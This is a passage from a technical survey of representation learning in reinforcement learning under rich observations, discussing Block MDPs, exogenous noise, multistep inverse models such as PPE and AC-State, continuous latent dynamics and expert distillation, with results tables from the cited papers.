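In the experiments, the researchers gave one physical parameter, such as the mass of a pole, eight values. They trained on four and tested on two values between these and two beyond them. Every method did worse on the held-out values, but theirs did better than five alternatives, including a version without the distance rule. When the agent has no data from the new environment, it uses the average of the training codes, so the advantage there comes from better shared training, not from recognising what has changed. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) instead computes the code from a window of recent experience. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also requires merged states to agree on which action explains a given transition.

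After some changes, no agent can reliably choose the right action at first. If two machines have identical displays but swapped buttons, any first press is wrong on one of them, though an agent with memory knows which button is right after one press. For this reason, *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does not try to find the best policy for every environment without new data, which is provably impossible for some families of environments.

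The rules can also stay the same while the agent moves to places it has never been. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, trained two world models in one room of a four-room grid and tested their predictions in the other three. Errors rose sharply in the new rooms when the input was the agent's position and direction, but stayed much more stable when it was the distance to nearby obstacles. Mesbah and Wu chose the distances because a change of location barely affects them, so the experiment shows what a good representation could achieve but doesn't show that agents learn one.

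### Reusing a representation

An agent that has to learn a new task may be able to keep its decoder. *Provable Benefits of Representational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Song and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that explores several source tasks and then reuses the learned features in a target task. Its main Block MDP example is a family of tasks with the same latent transitions and a shared decoder but different emission maps, such as rooms with different wall colours or lighting. The theory requires every observation in the target task to occur in at least one source task, so it covers new mixtures of familiar observations but not unfamiliar ones.

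Under these conditions, and if some policy explores each source task thoroughly, the agent's regret in the target task is the same as if it had known the true features, up to a factor that grows when observations common in the target were rare in the source tasks. For example, if a kind of lighting appears in 1% of source observations and 50% of target observations, the factor is about 50. *The Limits of Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Latent Low-rank Structure* (2024) proves that the amount of source data needed grows at least with the square of a factor of this kind.

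The result requires a simulator that can start from any observation and draw the next one from any source task. Without it, transfer can fail even when the latent dynamics are identical. Suppose the machine's displays are always red in one training room and always green in the other, each episode starts in L or R at random, and there are no rewards yet. The learner can sort each room's displays into two groups, but it cannot tell which red group matches which green one. If it guesses wrong, its code 0 means L on red and R on green. In a target room with both colours, an agent that sees only the code cannot tell the states apart. Agarwal, Song and colleagues prove that for any pre-training method there is a family of tasks like this in which, with probability at least one half, every policy that relies only on the features and rewards falls short of the best value by at least one half.

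With a simulator, the learner can start from a red display, press "stay" and draw the next display from the green room. Both displays come from the same state, so the decoder has to give them the same name. A restrictive decoder class would also solve the problem. If it contained only the 21 single-pixel rules, no candidate could swap the state names when the colour changes.

They tested this on 25-step combination locks, with several source locks and one target. In one setting, all locks drew on the same observations, and in the other, each source lock had its own observations and the target mixed them. The table gives the average number of episodes in the target before the agent solved it.

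| How the agent got its features | Same observations | Separate observations |
|---|---|---|
| Given the true features | 7,048 | 7,336 |
| Source locks, with a simulator | 7,790 | 7,764 |
| Source locks, ordinary episodes only | 8,006 | failed |
| One source lock only | failed | failed |
| No pre-training (BRIEE) | 181,450 | 85,000 |

Features from one source lock failed because the learner can merge latent states that behave alike in that lock but not in the target. With several source locks, pre-training cut target episodes by a factor of 11 to 23. The table omits the episodes in the source locks, so pre-training is worthwhile only if those are easy to collect, as in a simulator, or if the agent will reuse the features in many targets.

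## What if part of the observation changes on its own?

A repainted wall changes the picture between environments. Other parts of the picture, such as traffic outside a window or a television in the room, change during an episode regardless of what the agent does. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with ten positions, and there are 20 lamps in the background. At each step, each lamp keeps its setting with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches, whatever the robot does.

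The lamps usually keep their settings from one step to the next, so their pattern counts as part of the latent state, just as a slow pixel's value would on the two-button machine. Lamps redrawn at random at every step would be harmless, like the machine's noise pixels. With lamps that keep their settings, the corridor has 10 × 2²⁰ = 10,485,760 latent states, although the robot can influence only the part of the state that takes ten values. The usual guarantees still hold but are too loose to be useful. For example, OLIVE's bound grows as S³, so the lamps multiply it by about 10¹⁸.

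Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, defined the exogenous Block MDP for such cases. Its latent state is a pair (s, ξ). The endogenous part s responds to actions, and the exogenous part ξ evolves by itself:

T(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · T(ξ′ | ξ).

The two parts also start independently. The block assumption still holds, so each observation determines both the position and the lamps. The aim is to learn with an amount of data that depends on the ten positions, not the million lamp patterns.

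An exogenous part of the observation can still affect the reward. For example, a battery operator may have no influence on the price of electricity, but that price affects the operator's profit. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, study problems in which the exogenous variables are a known part of the state, and prove that the main terms of the regret then depend only on the number of exogenous states. Most work on exogenous Block MDPs assumes that the reward does not depend on ξ, so the agent can discard ξ once it has identified which part of the image it is.

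### Predicting the next image or the past actions

HOMER trains a classifier to tell real transitions from mixed-up ones. In the corridor, about two lamps change in a real transition and about ten differ in a mixed-up one. A particular pattern that differs from the current one in two lamps is about 1,600 times as likely to come next as to turn up by chance. Knowing the robot's position and move makes a particular next position at most ten times as likely, if the robot visits all positions equally often. The best classifier therefore relies mainly on the lamps, and HOMER needs a separate group for nearly every combination of position and lamps. An autoencoder, or any model that predicts the next image, also has to represent the lamps.

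Predicting the robot's own actions avoids this. Suppose the robot follows a fixed sequence of moves v, which Efroni and colleagues call a path, and then sees x. The probability of x splits into three factors:

P(x | v) = q(x | s, ξ) · P(s | v) · P(ξ).

If the robot picked v at random from a list of equally likely paths, Bayes' rule gives

P(v | x) = P(s | v) / Σ P(s | v′), summed over all paths v′ on the list.

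The two factors that contain the lamps are the same for every path, so they cancel. The best guess about the path depends only on the robot's position, so an encoder that also stores the lamps predicts the path no better.

This works only if the robot's moves don't depend on the lamps. If the robot tended to go right whenever lamp 3 was lit, lamp 3 would help predict its moves. Random moves meet this condition, but a robot that chooses its moves with a half-trained decoder may react to the lamps by accident.

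### PPE: comparing paths

Efroni and colleagues' Predictive Path Elimination (PPE) algorithm builds a policy cover out of paths. Like the simpler version of PCID for deterministic environments, it tries every known path followed by each action. It then trains a classifier to predict from the final observation which path the agent took, and removes duplicate paths that lead to the same place.

Suppose the robot starts at position 5 and moves twice. Of the four possible paths, left-left ends at 3, left-right and right-left end at 5, and right-right ends at 7. On any image taken at position 5, the classifier gives left-right and right-left a probability of one half each, whatever the lamps show. PPE compares two paths by how much their probabilities differ, averaged over all the images. For left-right and right-left this average is 0, so PPE drops one of them. For left-left and left-right it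 is 1/2.

In general, with deterministic moves and n paths, the difference is 0 if two paths end in the same endogenous state and 2/n if they don't. PPE sets the threshold at 5/(8n), which allows for some classifier error. At most ten paths remain after each step, so the classifier never chooses among more than 20, even though a 20-step episode allows 524,288 sequences of moves.

The number of episodes grows as S²A²H · log|F|, where S counts only endogenous states and F is the set of candidate classifiers. With ten positions, two moves, 20 steps, a billion candidates and a 5% chance of failure, the algorithm's formula gives at most 190,000 episodes per step.

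The theorem relies on the strong assumption that the robot's start is nearly fixed and its moves are nearly deterministic. In this example, it applies only if the robot slips at most about once in 1,600 moves, so it doesn't cover the worn machine, whose buttons misfire one time in ten. Randomness is a problem because the cancellation above holds for fixed sequences of moves but not for policies that react to observations, and fixed sequences control an unreliable robot poorly.

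Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on combination locks with ten actions and a fixed start. They added as many exogenous bits as the lock had steps, and each bit flipped with probability 0.1 per step. The table shows which lock lengths each algorithm solved. A length counts as solved if the median of five runs reached the target within 500,000 episodes.

| Algorithm | Lock lengths solved, out of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps |
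|---|---|
| PPO | None |
| PPO with RND | 5 and 10 |
| HOMER | None |
| HOMER with last-action prediction in place of its classifier | None |
| Actor-critic agent with a learned bisimulation metric | None |
| PPE | All |

To find out why HOMER failed, the researchers measured its decoder on a two-step lock. The decoder was accurate without exogenous bits, but its accuracy collapsed when they added 100. The lock suits PPE because its transitions are deterministic and a fixed sequence of actions opens it. A more varied test used a 7 × 7 grid with five drifting coloured ellipses drawn over the image. With 200,000 episodes per step, PPE never merged two paths that led to different states. In about 200,000 comparisons, it failed to merge only a few dozen pairs that it should have merged, which requires some extra data but doesn't harm exploration.

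### AC-State and a robot arm

PPE needs episodes that restart in the same place, which a physical robot rarely gets. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) introduces AC-State, which instead learns one encoder from a single long run. AC-State trains a network to predict the first action taken between two observations k steps apart, for random values of k up to a limit K. The network's only inputs are k and the encoder's outputs for the two observations.

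An encoder that copied the whole image would predict the action just as well. AC-State therefore looks for the encoder with the fewest distinct codes among those that predict best. In practice, the network has to pick each code from a limited list, and a penalty discourages it from storing information it doesn't need.

Lamb and colleagues moved a robot arm at random among nine positions for six hours and took a photograph after every move, 14,000 in all. A television playing a video, flashing lights, a colour-changing lamp and drinking-bird toys surrounded the arm. The researchers compared five ways to train the encoder, and tested each encoder's output by training a second network to predict the arm's position from it.

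| What the encoder learns to do | Position read correctly | Error in the learned transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the image | 20.8% | 82.2% |
| Predict the next image | 21.3% | 76.4% |
| Match related images (contrastive learning) | 33.1% | 66.1% |
| Predict the last action | 86.8% | 16.6% |
| Predict the first of up to K actions (AC-State) | 99.8% | 0.5% |

Guessing would be right 11% of the time. The first three encoders stored the television and the lights, while the last two discarded them. The encoder trained to predict only the last action merged the three positions in the middle row, as expected from theory. If walls block sideways moves in that row, the arm can enter and leave it only vertically, so each move can be recovered without knowing the column. Over two moves the column matters, because going right and then down ends in a different column from going down and then right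 into a wall.

The code can also guide exploration. In one test, the agent shared its image with eight other agents wandering through their own mazes, and a third of its actions sent it back to the start. The agent counted visits to each code, planned a route to a rarely visited one, and took one random action at the start of each trip to provide training data. It found all 68 positions within 25,000 steps, while agents with the first three kinds of encoder found 20 to 25. AC-State needed a list of about 80 codes to do this, and with 50 it explored 81% of the positions.

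### Two gaps in the proof

Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) show in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* that K = D is not always enough, even if the agent can get from any endogenous state to any other within D steps. Lamb and colleagues had claimed that it is enough under this assumption.

Suppose a tram leaves a junction on either a short loop with one stop, Park, or a long loop with two stops, Bank and then Castle. The driver's only choice is at the junction. The longest trip, from Park to Castle, takes three steps, so D = 3. One step after leaving the junction, the tram is at Bank or Park. After two steps it is at Castle or the junction, and after three it is at the junction, Bank or Park. Within these three steps, Castle and Park are never both possible after the same number of steps. The network is given the number of steps k, so it can predict the driver's choice perfectly even if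 Castle and Park share a code, and AC-State selects the encoder with fewer codes. An agent with that encoder can't plan to visit Castle in particular.

After four steps the tram could be at either stop, so K = 4 separates them. Levine and colleagues call this number the witness distance of the two states, which is the smallest k for which some third state leads to both in exactly k steps. They prove that whenever it is finite, it is at most 2D² + D, or 21 steps for D = 3 and 210 for D = 10. They also construct environments in which AC-State fails unless K is at least about D²/2, so the K needed in the worst case grows quadratically with D.

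The witness distance can also be infinite. Suppose both loops now have two stops, so every trip back to the junction takes three steps. The network can tell which loop the tram took without distinguishing the first stop from the second, because k already determines which stop it is. The two stops on each loop therefore get the same code, however large K is. That code is sometimes followed by itself and sometimes by the junction, so the agent can't plan with it.

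ACDF fixes this by adding a second network that predicts the next code from the current code and the action. Because endogenous moves are deterministic, this network can predict perfectly with the correct encoder, but not with one that merges the two stops. With this addition, unlimited data, and K at least as large as the largest finite witness distance, every encoder that minimizes the training error is correct.

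The same analysis casts doubt on an example that Lamb and colleagues use against predicting only the last action. In a ring of six states, one action moves forwards and the other backwards. Merging each state with the one opposite leaves a ring of three in which every action can still be recovered. The merge discards only whether the state is odd or even. The agent alternates between odd and even states whatever it does, so this bit is exogenous by definition and the smaller ring is a correct answer. It does harm only if the reward depends on the discarded bit.

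Levine and colleagues trained neural networks on images of the nine mazes and on a similar environment with periodic moves. AC-State and ACDF both found a usable encoder in all 20 runs on the original mazes. On the periodic version, AC-State succeeded in 1 run of 20 and ACDF in 19. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that AC-State's failures are in some sense edge cases. A single state where the agent can stay put is enough for AC-State to work with K = D, and the robot arm had a "stay" action.

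### What resets buy

None of these results covers a robot whose moves have random outcomes. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) shows that an agent can handle random endogenous moves if, during training, it can return to any observation it has already seen and continue from there. Simulators usually allow such resets, but the finished policy has to work without them.

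Their first algorithm, SimGolf, follows the most optimistic remaining value function, as OLIVE does, and discards candidates whose predictions are inconsistent from one step to the next. A candidate predicts an average over next observations, but a single transition shows only one of them. Suppose a move leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1. The correct prediction, 0.5, has a squared error of 0.25 on every transition, so a correct candidate looks inconsistent. With resets, the agent can repeat the move 100 times from the same observation and average the results, which cuts the squared error due to chance to about 0.0025.

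Without resets, an algorithm can subtract the error of the best available predictor, as BRIEE does. This requires the learner's class to contain a predictor that can express each candidate's average value at the next step. In an ordinary Block MDP it does, because the next step depends only on the current latent state. In the corridor, a wrong candidate may depend on a lamp. Its average value at the next step then depends on the lamp's current state, which no function of the robot's position can express.

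SimGolf needs on the order of H⁵S³A³ · log|Φ|/ε⁴ episodes, where Φ is the decoder class, with no term for the lamps. This was the first guarantee for exogenous Block MDPs in general. The bound holds because policies in the corridor can spread over the observations in at most S·A essentially different ways, however the lamps behave. But like OLIVE, SimGolf requires a search over candidates that nobody knows how to do efficiently.

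A second algorithm, RVFS, avoids the search. It keeps a small list of informative situations, returns to them to test its value estimates, and adds a new situation whenever a test fails. Its version for exogenous Block MDPs requires that successive exogenous states be only weakly related, meaning that no pair may occur together more than C times as often as it would if the two were independent. The bound grows as C⁸S⁸H³⁶A⁹/ε²⁶, which is far too large to be practical. C can also be large. A lamp that keeps its setting with probability 0.9 makes a matching pair 1.8 times as likely as chance, so 20 such lamps give C = 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000. Each extra lamp multiplies the bound by 1.8⁸, or about 110, so the bound still grows exponentially with the number of lamps even though the definition leaves them out of the state count.

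Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that the assumptions behind SimGolf are not enough without resets. If they are right, no number of ordinary episodes can fully replace a simulator that can restart anywhere.

### Videos behind simulated robots

In 2020, Amy Zhang, McAllister and colleagues took a different approach with deep networks. Their method, DBC (Deep Bisimulation for Control), trains an encoder so that the distance between the codes of two observations matches a bisimulation distance based on rewards and next states under the agent's current policy. They tested it on simulated robots with natural videos playing in the background. Many later papers reused this test, and DBC became the standard baseline.

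The videos were grayscale. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison and found that, for several agents, the grayscale videos were barely harder than a plain background. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) uses full-colour videos from the same kind of source because they may be harder.

They compared seven agents on 14 robot tasks with image input and six kinds of background, and on 20 tasks in which the agent observes the robot's state mixed with random numbers. One agent was SAC (soft actor-critic), a standard agent for continuous control that trains its encoder on reward alone. The other six build on SAC. DeepMDP also trains the encoder to predict the reward and the next code (self-prediction), and the other five train it to match some distance between states.

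DBC was the worst of the seven agents. RAP, which uses a different distance, was best on images. Plain SAC and DeepMDP did well, even though earlier papers had often left them out. SAC lost little performance on unseen videos when the videos were grayscale, but every agent generalised poorly from one still background image to another.

Layer normalization, which rescales each code to a standard mean and spread, mattered more than the distances. The table shows averages of the scores, out of 1,000, that Luo and colleagues report for six of the tasks without images.

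| Agent | Objectives besides reward | Without layer normalization | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | None | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | Self-prediction, reward prediction | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Distance, self-prediction, reward prediction | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | Distance, self-prediction, reward prediction | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Distance | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Distance, self-prediction, reward prediction | 399 | 491 |
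| SimSR | Distance, self-prediction | 776 | 772 |

SimSR gains nothing because it already rescales its codes. In earlier comparisons, improvements attributed to the distance probably came from rescaling and self-prediction.

Luo and colleagues also measured directly how well an encoder ignores the background, because scores alone don't show this. They computed P, the average distance between codes for observations with the same robot pose but different noise, and N, the average distance between codes for two random observations. The denoising factor, (N − P)/(N + P), is 1 for an encoder that ignores the noise completely and 0 for one that places observations of the same pose as far apart as random ones. They then trained separate encoders on one objective each, using data from the same SAC agent. Training on self-prediction filtered noise better than training on any of the distances, and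 adding a distance to self-prediction generally didn't help.

World models that redraw the image do badly, as the lamp example would suggest. *MInCo* (2025) reports that the score of Dreamer, one such agent, fell from 746 to 100 on a running task when the background moved, while the new method's score fell only from 825 to 736. Tests have also become harder. The Distracting Control Suite changes the robot's colour and the camera angle as well as the video. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026), SAC trained on randomly altered images averaged only 270 over six of the suite's tasks, on videos it had not seen. The suite's moving backgrounds can also hide part of the robot, which breaks the block assumption.

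The problem also arises in models that learn from videos without action labels. These models infer a "latent action" from two successive images by learning to reconstruct the second from the first. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) describes the setting as an exogenous Block MDP, in which the change between two images mixes the effects of the action with changes in the background. Storing both in the latent action helps the model reconstruct the second image.

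### Where theory and practice disagree

Luo and colleagues found that random noise on every background pixel was the hardest of their six backgrounds, and a grayscale video was among the easiest. This is the opposite of the ranking in theory, where noise that is redrawn at every step is the easy case, because an ordinary Block MDP allows it, and noise that persists is the hard one. The difference may be partly because a looping video has few exogenous states, one per frame, whereas 20 lamps, each on or off, have about a million. The rest of the explanation probably lies in training. The theoretical results concern how much data is needed to choose a decoder from a given class, not how easily a convolutional network learns to recognize a robot against a noisy background.

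The two also differ on objectives. An exact bisimulation distance ignores exogenous noise completely, but the agents use approximations that depend on the current policy. If that policy reacts to the background, two images of the same pose can get different expected rewards, and the distance then keeps the background in the code. The agents also estimate distances for their current policy from data that older policies collected. Self-prediction filtered noise best, although it isn't guaranteed to ignore noise. A code that includes the lamps can also predict its own future, since the lamps' current state is a good guide to their next one.

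Multi-step action prediction has the strongest theory, but the comparison doesn't show how it ranks, because Luo and colleagues removed action prediction from the one agent that used it to isolate the effect of the distances. Agents built for practical use also depart from the theory. For example, *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) trains with single-step action prediction on continuous states and doesn't limit the number of codes. Its appendix lists these choices as departures from the conditions under which AC-State is proved correct.

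Rewards probably explain much of the disagreement. Most of the simulated robots receive a reward at nearly every step, so even plain SAC gets a steady signal about which parts of the image matter. On Efroni and colleagues' locks, the agent with a bisimulation metric failed at every length, because before the first reward its objective favours giving all observations the same code.

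## What can be done when the hidden states are continuous, numerous or not fully visible?

A robot arm can stop at any angle, so it has infinitely many latent states, and a bound that grows with their number S gives no guarantee. Ten boxes in a warehouse have finitely many arrangements, but far too many to visit. A camera image shows where a car is but not how fast it is moving, so one observation does not determine the state. Each case breaks a different assumption, and researchers have replaced each assumption in a different way.

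### Continuous states

Song, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Latent Dynamics*, keep the block assumption but let latent states and actions vary continuously. Instead of a small S, they assume smoothness, which means that nearby states and actions have nearly the same consequences. If D measures the distance between two pairs of state and action, then

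‖P(· | s, a) − P(· | s′, a′)‖ ≤ D((s, a), (s′, a′)),

and the rewards obey the same inequality. The left-hand side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event.

This condition excludes machines whose movements are exact. Suppose a cart always moves one metre, so it goes from 2.00 m to 3.00 m and from 2.01 m to 3.01 m. The two outcomes never coincide, so their total variation distance is 1, although the starting points are only a centimetre apart. If every move has a random error with a standard deviation of one metre, the distance drops to about 0.004 and the condition holds.

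With smooth dynamics, a learner can divide the state space into cells and treat each cell as one state, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension. A grid with 400 cells in two dimensions has 64 million in six. Song and colleagues prove that a search over value functions similar to OLIVE's needs a number of episodes on the order of

H^(2d + k + 3) · log N / ε^(2d + k + 2),

where k is the dimension of the actions, d is the dimension of states and actions together, and N is the number of candidate decoders. The number of possible observations does not appear. For a cart that moves in any direction on a floor, d is 4 and k is 2, so the bound grows as 1/ε¹². If the agent could see the state, the best possible rate would be 1/ε⁶. At ε = 0.1 that is a trillion against a million, and nobody knows whether the gap is necessary.

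When the agent sees the state, a weaker kind of smoothness is enough, in which only the optimal values change gradually from state to state. This is not enough when the state is hidden behind an emission map. Song and colleagues prove that the number of episodes needed can then grow almost in proportion to N, rather than to its logarithm, unless the observations are few or the horizon is short. Smoothness in the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, is stronger than this condition but weaker than the earlier one. The precise cart satisfies it, since its two outcomes are a centimetre apart, but whether this kind of smoothness allows efficient learning is an open question.

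### Why the older training tasks fail

The training tasks of HOMER and MusIK do not carry over directly to continuous states. Both rely on a predictor that depends on observations only through their latent states. With a few states, a small table can represent any such predictor. With continuous states, the learner needs another limited class that contains the right predictor. Smooth functions are the natural choice, but the right predictor may not be smooth.

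Suppose a robot at position 0.500 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling into a ditch if it goes left, and none if it goes right. At position 0.501 the risks are reversed. Each action's chance of a fall changes by only 0.001 over a distance of 0.001, as smoothness allows. But if the robot is in the ditch, it must have gone left if it started at 0.500 and right if it started at 0.501, so the best guess about its action flips over that distance. The correct output of HOMER's classifier also changes abruptly, dropping from at least one half to zero over the same distance for a move left into the ditch.

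Predicting averages avoids this problem. The average of a bounded test function, such as "1 if the robot is in the ditch, otherwise 0", changes gradually with the latent state, even if the test function jumps. Song and colleagues' method, BCRL.C, therefore looks for a decoder from which smooth functions can predict the average of every test function. It uses BRIEE's contest, including the subtraction of a rival's error, but requires all the predictors to be smooth. The guaranteed error falls as one over the (d + 1)th root of the number of samples, so halving it for the cart on the floor takes 32 times as much data.

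CRIEE combines this objective with exploration bonuses like BRIEE's, which it bases on visits to cells of the learned codes. It is more practical than the search over value functions, but the exponents in its bound grow with the square of d.

The experiments tested the decoder but not the exploration. In three simulated mazes, a point moved in two dimensions with some noise, and the learner saw a 100 × 100 image in which one lit pixel marked the point's position. Song and colleagues trained a decoder on 500,000 samples from random movement, then computed the codes of 10,000 positions and grouped them into 16 clusters. The clusters followed the walls. Without the smoothness requirement, they ran across walls, which would mislead an agent planning a route. The researchers compared the clusters only in pictures, without a numerical score.

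They also trained agents on recorded data from two simulated walking and running robots, using frozen decoders. BCRL.C did about as well as PCLaSt, the strongest earlier method on that benchmark, and much better than a decoder with random weights. The researchers had removed exogenous noise from the images, because BCRL.C is not designed to filter it.

### Latent environments of any kind

Continuous states are one example of a broader problem. *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* studies whether environments that are easy to learn when the agent sees the states remain easy when it sees only observations. The paper keeps the block assumption and gives the agent a class of N decoders that contains the true one. Learning from observations counts as easy if the number of episodes needed is polynomial in log N and in the number usually needed when the states are visible.

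A problem that is easy when the agent sees the latent states often does not stay easy when they are hidden, even if the agent knows every latent transition and reward in advance. One example has 1,024 binary trees, each with 1,024 numbered leaves. An episode starts at the root of a random tree, and ten left-or-right choices lead to a leaf. The agent earns 1 if the leaf's number matches the tree's number and 0 otherwise. Since the agent already knows the transitions and rewards, it needs no practice if it sees the tree's true number.

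Now suppose the observation shows the wrong tree number, shifted by a fixed amount that the agent doesn't know. The decoder class has one member for each of the 1,024 possible shifts, and the logarithm of its size is about 7. Apart from their rewards, the trees look alike, so the agent can learn the shift only from the reward, and each episode tests one guess. The agent needs about 500 episodes on average. With a million trees it needs about 500,000, while the logarithm rises only to 14. This is consistent with the guarantees for Block MDPs, because their bounds grow with the number of latent states, and a million trees have more than a trillion.

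The table lists some of the results. The researchers proved the negative ones by embedding examples like the trees in each class.

| What the learner knows about the latent environment | Still easy behind an emission map? |
|---|---|
| It has few states | Yes |
| It has low rank | Yes |
| All its rules, which are deterministic | Yes |
| All its rules, which involve chance | No |
| It has low Bellman rank | No |
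| It belongs to a known class with low pushforward coverability | Yes |
| It belongs to a known class with low coverability for every policy | Unknown |

Structure in the value functions, such as low Bellman rank, usually stops helping when the states are hidden behind rich observations. The agent needs a good decoder to use this structure, and the structure is too weak to help it find one. Structure in the transitions sometimes still helps, because the transitions affect the sequence of observations the agent sees.

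Pushforward coverability is the most general condition in the table that is known to work. An environment has coefficient C if some fixed distribution over next states gives every state at least 1/C of the probability with which any state and action can lead to it. Equivalently, C is the sum, over all next states, of the highest probability with which any single state and action leads there. If the sum differs between steps, C is the largest one. With S latent states, C is at most S, and with rank d it is at most d. In the tree example, the right choice at a leaf's parent always leads to that leaf, so each of the 1,048,576 leaves adds 1 to the sum and C is 1,048,576.

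Random errors in movement lower C. For a cart that can aim for any point on a ten-metre track, C is about 5 if the standard deviation of its landing error is one metre and about 41 if it is ten centimetres. C grows without limit as the error shrinks towards zero.

The theorem bounds the number of episodes by a polynomial in C, the number of actions, the horizon, 1/ε, log N and the logarithm of the number of candidate latent environments. The bound depends on the number of latent states only through the logarithm of its logarithm, which is about 5 for 10¹⁰⁰ states.

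The proof is difficult because the learner has no model of how observations arise. When the true state is s, a wrong decoder outputs each of the other states with some fixed probability, so it acts like a random relabelling that the learner doesn't know. To handle this, the researchers take random combinations of a candidate environment's transition probabilities. This gives a short list of features that can predict the averages of a very large set of functions without the learner having to know those functions, so the features also work for functions distorted by the relabelling.

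### Running an ordinary algorithm on decoded states

The same paper describes a reduction, O2L, that turns any algorithm for visible states into one for observations. In each of T rounds, O2L picks a decoder using the data so far, restarts the algorithm from scratch and runs it for K episodes on decoded states. While the decoder is inaccurate, the algorithm is applied to a partially observable problem, which it was not designed for.

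The tree example rules out a general guarantee, so the researchers add information. In one version, the agent learns the true latent states after each training episode, as it could in a simulator, but must do without them once training is over. The expected loss is then at most

(loss of the ordinary algorithm after K episodes with true states) + (2K/T) · (total decoding errors),

where the total over all rounds is about H · log N, up to logarithmic factors. The factor K is there because one bad decoder can spoil all K episodes of a round.

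If the ordinary algorithm needs 1,000 episodes of ten steps and there are a billion candidate decoders, O2L needs about 4.2 million rounds, or 4.2 billion episodes, to push the second term below 0.1. The reduction is general because it makes no assumption about the latent environment or the algorithm. A second version doesn't need the revealed states, but it requires stronger assumptions about the function classes so that the learner can fit a latent model that predicts its own next state.

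### States made of many parts

If each of ten boxes can be in 100 places, the warehouse has 10²⁰ latent states. But the state consists of ten factors, one for each box, and if each box moves independently of the others, ten small tables describe all the transitions.

*Provable Rich Observation Reinforcement Learning with Combinatorial Latent States*, by Misra, Liu and colleagues, studies environments of this kind in which the agent sees only rich observations, such as camera images, that determine all the factors. Their algorithm, FactoRL, has to discover the factors as well as their values. It does so by using noise-contrastive learning, the kind of real-or-fake classification that HOMER uses, to find structure in how the latent state produces observations. The number of episodes it needs is polynomial in the number of factors, not the number of states, and depends only very weakly on the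 size of the observation space.

The guarantee on computing time assumes that the agent already has an efficient planner. This is a strong assumption, because even with ten accurate tables, the agent has to plan over 10²⁰ arrangements.

### When one observation is not enough

A single image shows a car's position, and two successive images also show its speed. Agents that play Atari games from pixels have long used this idea by taking the last four images as input. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (Efroni, Jin and colleagues, 2022) analyses m-step decodable environments, where a short window of recent steps determines the latent state. The window contains m observations, including the current one, so a Block MDP has m = 1.

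The simplest approach is to treat each such window as one state, which gives an ordinary MDP. But with the two-button machine's 2,097,152 displays and m = 2, there are 8.8 trillion windows.

Efroni and colleagues prove that in the worst case an agent needs on the order of A^m/ε² episodes, even when there are few possible observations. They reuse the POMDP in which a good and a bad state look the same and only a perfect sequence of actions improves the final reward. If an episode has m steps, the agent's own actions determine whether it is still in the good state, so the environment satisfies the assumption, but there are still A^m sequences to test. With ten actions, each additional step of memory can therefore multiply the number of episodes needed by ten.

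For rich observations, the m-GOLF algorithm removes the dependence on the number of observations. Like SimGolf, it follows the most optimistic value function consistent with the data. It needs on the order of H³ · A^m · S/ε² episodes, multiplied by the logarithm of the size of a function class. That class must contain the correct value function and the correct one-step prediction for every candidate value function. Nobody knows how to remove this requirement.

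OLIVE's analysis already fails when m is 2. A candidate value function then also depends on the previous observation, so two policies that reach a state equally often can produce different average errors. Efroni and colleagues construct an environment where the Bellman rank grows in proportion to the number of observations and OLIVE needs that many episodes.

An imaginary policy restores the low rank. Suppose that just before the step under test, the agent switches to a policy that chooses its action from the current latent state and observation, with the same average probabilities as the candidate's own policy. The last two observations and the action between them then have the same joint distribution as before, so the candidate's average error does not change. But everything earlier now affects that error only through one latent state, so the rank is again at most S. No agent can run this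 policy, because it requires knowing the latent state. m-GOLF instead takes random actions for the last m steps, which introduces the factor A^m.

### Copying an expert that sees the state

When a simulator reveals the latent state during training, one can train an expert on the true states, which is comparatively easy, and then train a student to imitate the expert from images alone. Roboticists call this expert distillation. According to *To Distill or Decide?*, Cai and colleagues proved in 2024 that when a window of observations determines the state, access to the latent state during training reduces the complexity of learning from exponential in the window's length to polynomial. But the polynomial includes the number of possible observations, so the result does not cover rich observations.

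*To Distill or Decide?* tested the suspicion that images of moving robots do not fully determine the state, by training networks to predict a simulated robot's state from its last one to five images. Errors were largest at the start of an episode and never disappeared. Joint angles were easy to predict, with normalized errors as low as 0.006, while the angular velocity of an ankle had an error of 0.82. Better networks or more data might have reduced these errors, so the test does not prove that the information is missing from the images.

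Their theoretical model is the δ-perturbed Block MDP, in which each observation comes from the state's own block with probability 1 − δ and from an arbitrary distribution with probability δ. The Gaussian noise in Du and colleagues' lock makes blocks overlap in a similar way. The student sees the last L observations and actions.

If the latent transitions are deterministic, then with unlimited data the student's loss is at most a constant times δ, plus 2H√S · (8δ)^(L/2). The first term does not grow with the horizon because, with deterministic transitions, each new observation adds evidence about the state, and little doubt remains after a few steps. The second term comes from forgetting older observations. With 100 latent states, 100 steps and δ = 0.01, it is about 0.08 for L = 8. For L of 6 or less it exceeds 1, the highest possible total reward, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the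 three images that the experiments mostly used.

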